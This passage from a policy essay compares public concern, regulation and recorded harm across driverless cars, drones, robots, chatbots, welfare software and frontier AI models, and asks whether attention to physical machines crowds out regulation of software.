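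Even compulsory reports have weaknesses. Companies write the accounts of their own crashes, and their wording can influence readers. Jang used a language model to classify these accounts and found 26 crashes in which data on the damaged areas indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Based on the companies' descriptions, the model classified only seven of them that way. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date could reflect the new threshold rather than better driving.

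Researchers can divide crashes by miles driven, but they have no common unit of exposure for chatbot conversations, loan decisions and drone flights. Even for chatbots alone, a rate per conversation would count a request for a recipe the same as a question about suicide.

For rare catastrophes, a lack of past victims doesn't show whether the risk is negligible or serious. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose rules that don't work if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof.

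### Laws, staff and public attention

Regulatory attention is harder to count than crashes. In 2025, legislators in all 50 US states introduced bills on AI, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That total includes study groups and rules for state agencies as well as duties for private companies, so it is a poor measure of strictness.

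In a narrower count of American laws from 2025 and 2026, more cover software than physical machines. By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws. California and New York had also passed laws on frontier models, and both states later banned AI toys. Congress passed no law specifically on driverless car safety, and neither of the bills on humanoid robots became law. It did pass the Take It Down Act in April 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

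However, counting statutes exaggerates the shift towards software, because agencies can use existing powers to regulate machines without a new law. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones on security grounds. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to test automated driving and track its safety results. A state that wants to regulate chatbots usually has to pass a statute first, which adds to the count.

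Staffing figures suggest that regulators of machines are larger but not necessarily growing. Reuters reported in 2025 that NHTSA's workforce would fall from 772 to 555 after the Trump administration's job cuts. Most of them work on ordinary vehicles, so the total shows little about oversight of driverless cars. For frontier models, Congress allowed the US standards institute to spend up to $10 million in 2024 on its new AI Safety Institute. Britain's equivalent has about £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can spend considerably more on software without a body.

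Stories about people have drawn more public attention than warnings about technology. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in late August 2025. Public letters and international summits on the dangers of advanced AI had produced no similar rise. People can picture a grieving family even when the technology involved has no body.

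### Concern, rules and harm side by side

| System | Public concern | Rules in 2026 | Recorded harm | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 75% in Britain | Approval before use in California; loosening federal standards | Waymo has about 80% fewer injury crashes than people | Crash rates of other companies |
| Small drones | No comparable figure | Registration, and pilot tests for paid work | Roughly 4,000 US emergency visits in the late 2010s | Hours flown; rare collisions with aircraft |
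| Factory robots | No comparable figure | General workplace duties in the US; machinery law in the EU | 41 US deaths, 1992–2017 | Minor injuries |
| Companion chatbots | 63% in Britain for mental health chatbots | Disclosure and safety duties in 11 US states | Several deaths that led to lawsuits | Private conversations; other causes of a death |
| AI used in fraud | No comparable figure | Mainly ordinary criminal law | About $893 million in US complaints for 2025 | Victims who never notice the AI |
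| Welfare software | 59% in Britain | Data protection law; EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims under Robodebt | Errors that nobody challenges |
| Frontier models | Around 60% worry about loss of control in various polls | Disclosure and incident reporting | No disaster on the scale the laws describe | Rare catastrophes |

Welfare software shows the clearest mismatch in the table between recorded harm and regulatory attention. It has a long record of serious harm, and most of the British public worries about it, but governments rarely require outside approval before using it. Driverless cars, at least Waymo's, are closer to the opposite case because they need permits despite a low crash rate. That rate doesn't prove permits are unnecessary, since permits may be part of the reason only careful companies get to operate. Cruise stopped driverless operations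 soon after losing its driverless permits.

### Does fear predict law?

NHTSA has proposed loosening federal vehicle rules even though most American drivers are still afraid of driverless cars, so public fear does not reliably lead to stricter regulation. Waymo's crash record offers some justification for looser rules, but the proposals would also help companies that have published no comparable record.

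In Britain, concern and the law also moved in opposite directions, this time over software rather than a machine. Concern about welfare software rose sharply between the two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In June 2025, seven months after the second survey, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which relaxed the general restrictions on fully automated decisions.

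Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation, citing research suggesting that public opinion affects policy mainly when people consider an issue important compared with others. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can therefore tell a pollster they are afraid of driverless cars but vote based on the cost of living. Institutions and organised groups have more influence on issues that the public considers less important.

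Researchers who work for organisations that want to build public pressure for AI regulation tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. We can compare these results with the laws that passed. The researchers' jobs give them a reason to find a message that works, but no obvious reason to prefer one theme.

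The results only partly match the laws. Concern about children's safety led to a wave of chatbot laws. Concern about jobs mobilised people about as well, but policy on job losses remains thin. Catastrophic risk mobilised people least, yet California and New York passed laws about it, with researchers and some AI companies involved in the debate. Organised interests explain this pattern better than public fear does. Parents had a specific demand that few politicians wanted to oppose, while workers who fear losing their jobs to AI want many different things, some of which industry opposes.

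Searches for "AI regulation" jumped months after California's legislators introduced SB 243, so the rise in public interest can't have caused the bill, although it may have helped persuade the governor to sign it.

Horizon shows how much difference publicity can make. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on the branch operators' cases in 2009, and a court found serious faults in the software in 2019. In January 2024 ITV broadcast a drama about the scandal, and by May Parliament had passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions at once. The drama changed the response by showing millions of viewers facts that had been public for years, which supports the salience explanation for a system with no body.

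### Is attention a fixed stock?

Specialised agencies show little sign that the time they spend on machines would otherwise go to software. When NHTSA lost staff, for example, its vacant posts did not go to an office for chatbots. This weakens the worry about distraction, which assumes such a trade-off.

Legislatures are a better place to look for displacement, because the same members vote on both subjects. The House subcommittee that advanced the SELF DRIVE bill in February 2026 also handles consumer protection and children's online safety. Hearings on robotaxis could in principle delay a bill on chatbots, but the subcommittee had considered a package of children's online safety bills, some about chatbots, two months earlier.

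The year after the Cruise crash of October 2023, California's legislature passed both AB 1777, on traffic violations by driverless cars, and SB 1047, the strict bill on frontier models. This is rough evidence that lawmakers' attention isn't fixed, because if it were, the crash should have pushed software off the agenda. Governor Newsom signed AB 1777 and vetoed SB 1047 within days of each other. He was considering both bills at the time, so distraction by robotaxis is a poor explanation for the veto.

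The scandals provide stronger evidence. The Post Office began prosecuting people on Horizon data in 1999, before consumer drones or commercial robotaxis existed, so machines with bodies can't have distracted the British authorities from the prosecutions. Officials trusted the computer, disbelieved the people accused on the basis of its data, and had their own reputations to protect, and none of these causes depended on robots.

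A proper test would track hearings and laws on machines and on software in all 50 states over several years, then examine what happened to software bills after a widely reported crash nearby. If attention to machines displaces attention to software, states close to the crash should spend less time on software than similar states elsewhere. A simple correlation between the two kinds of legislation could miss some displacement, because states such as California legislate heavily on every kind of technology.

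Efforts to regulate robotaxis and frontier models probably compete for some of the same resources, even if they don't compete for headlines. Governments need people who understand machine learning, and the same engineer could test a driving system or a language model. Moving that engineer from robotaxis to frontier models might reduce total risk, or it might leave nobody able to notice a dangerous software update in a fleet of cars.

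Some software harms may also draw regulatory attention away from others. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, but postponed the duties for hiring and credit software. The ban probably didn't cause the delay, since technical standards were late. But if vivid cases do take legislators' time away from dull ones, a chatbot scandal could displace work on welfare software as easily as a robot crash could.
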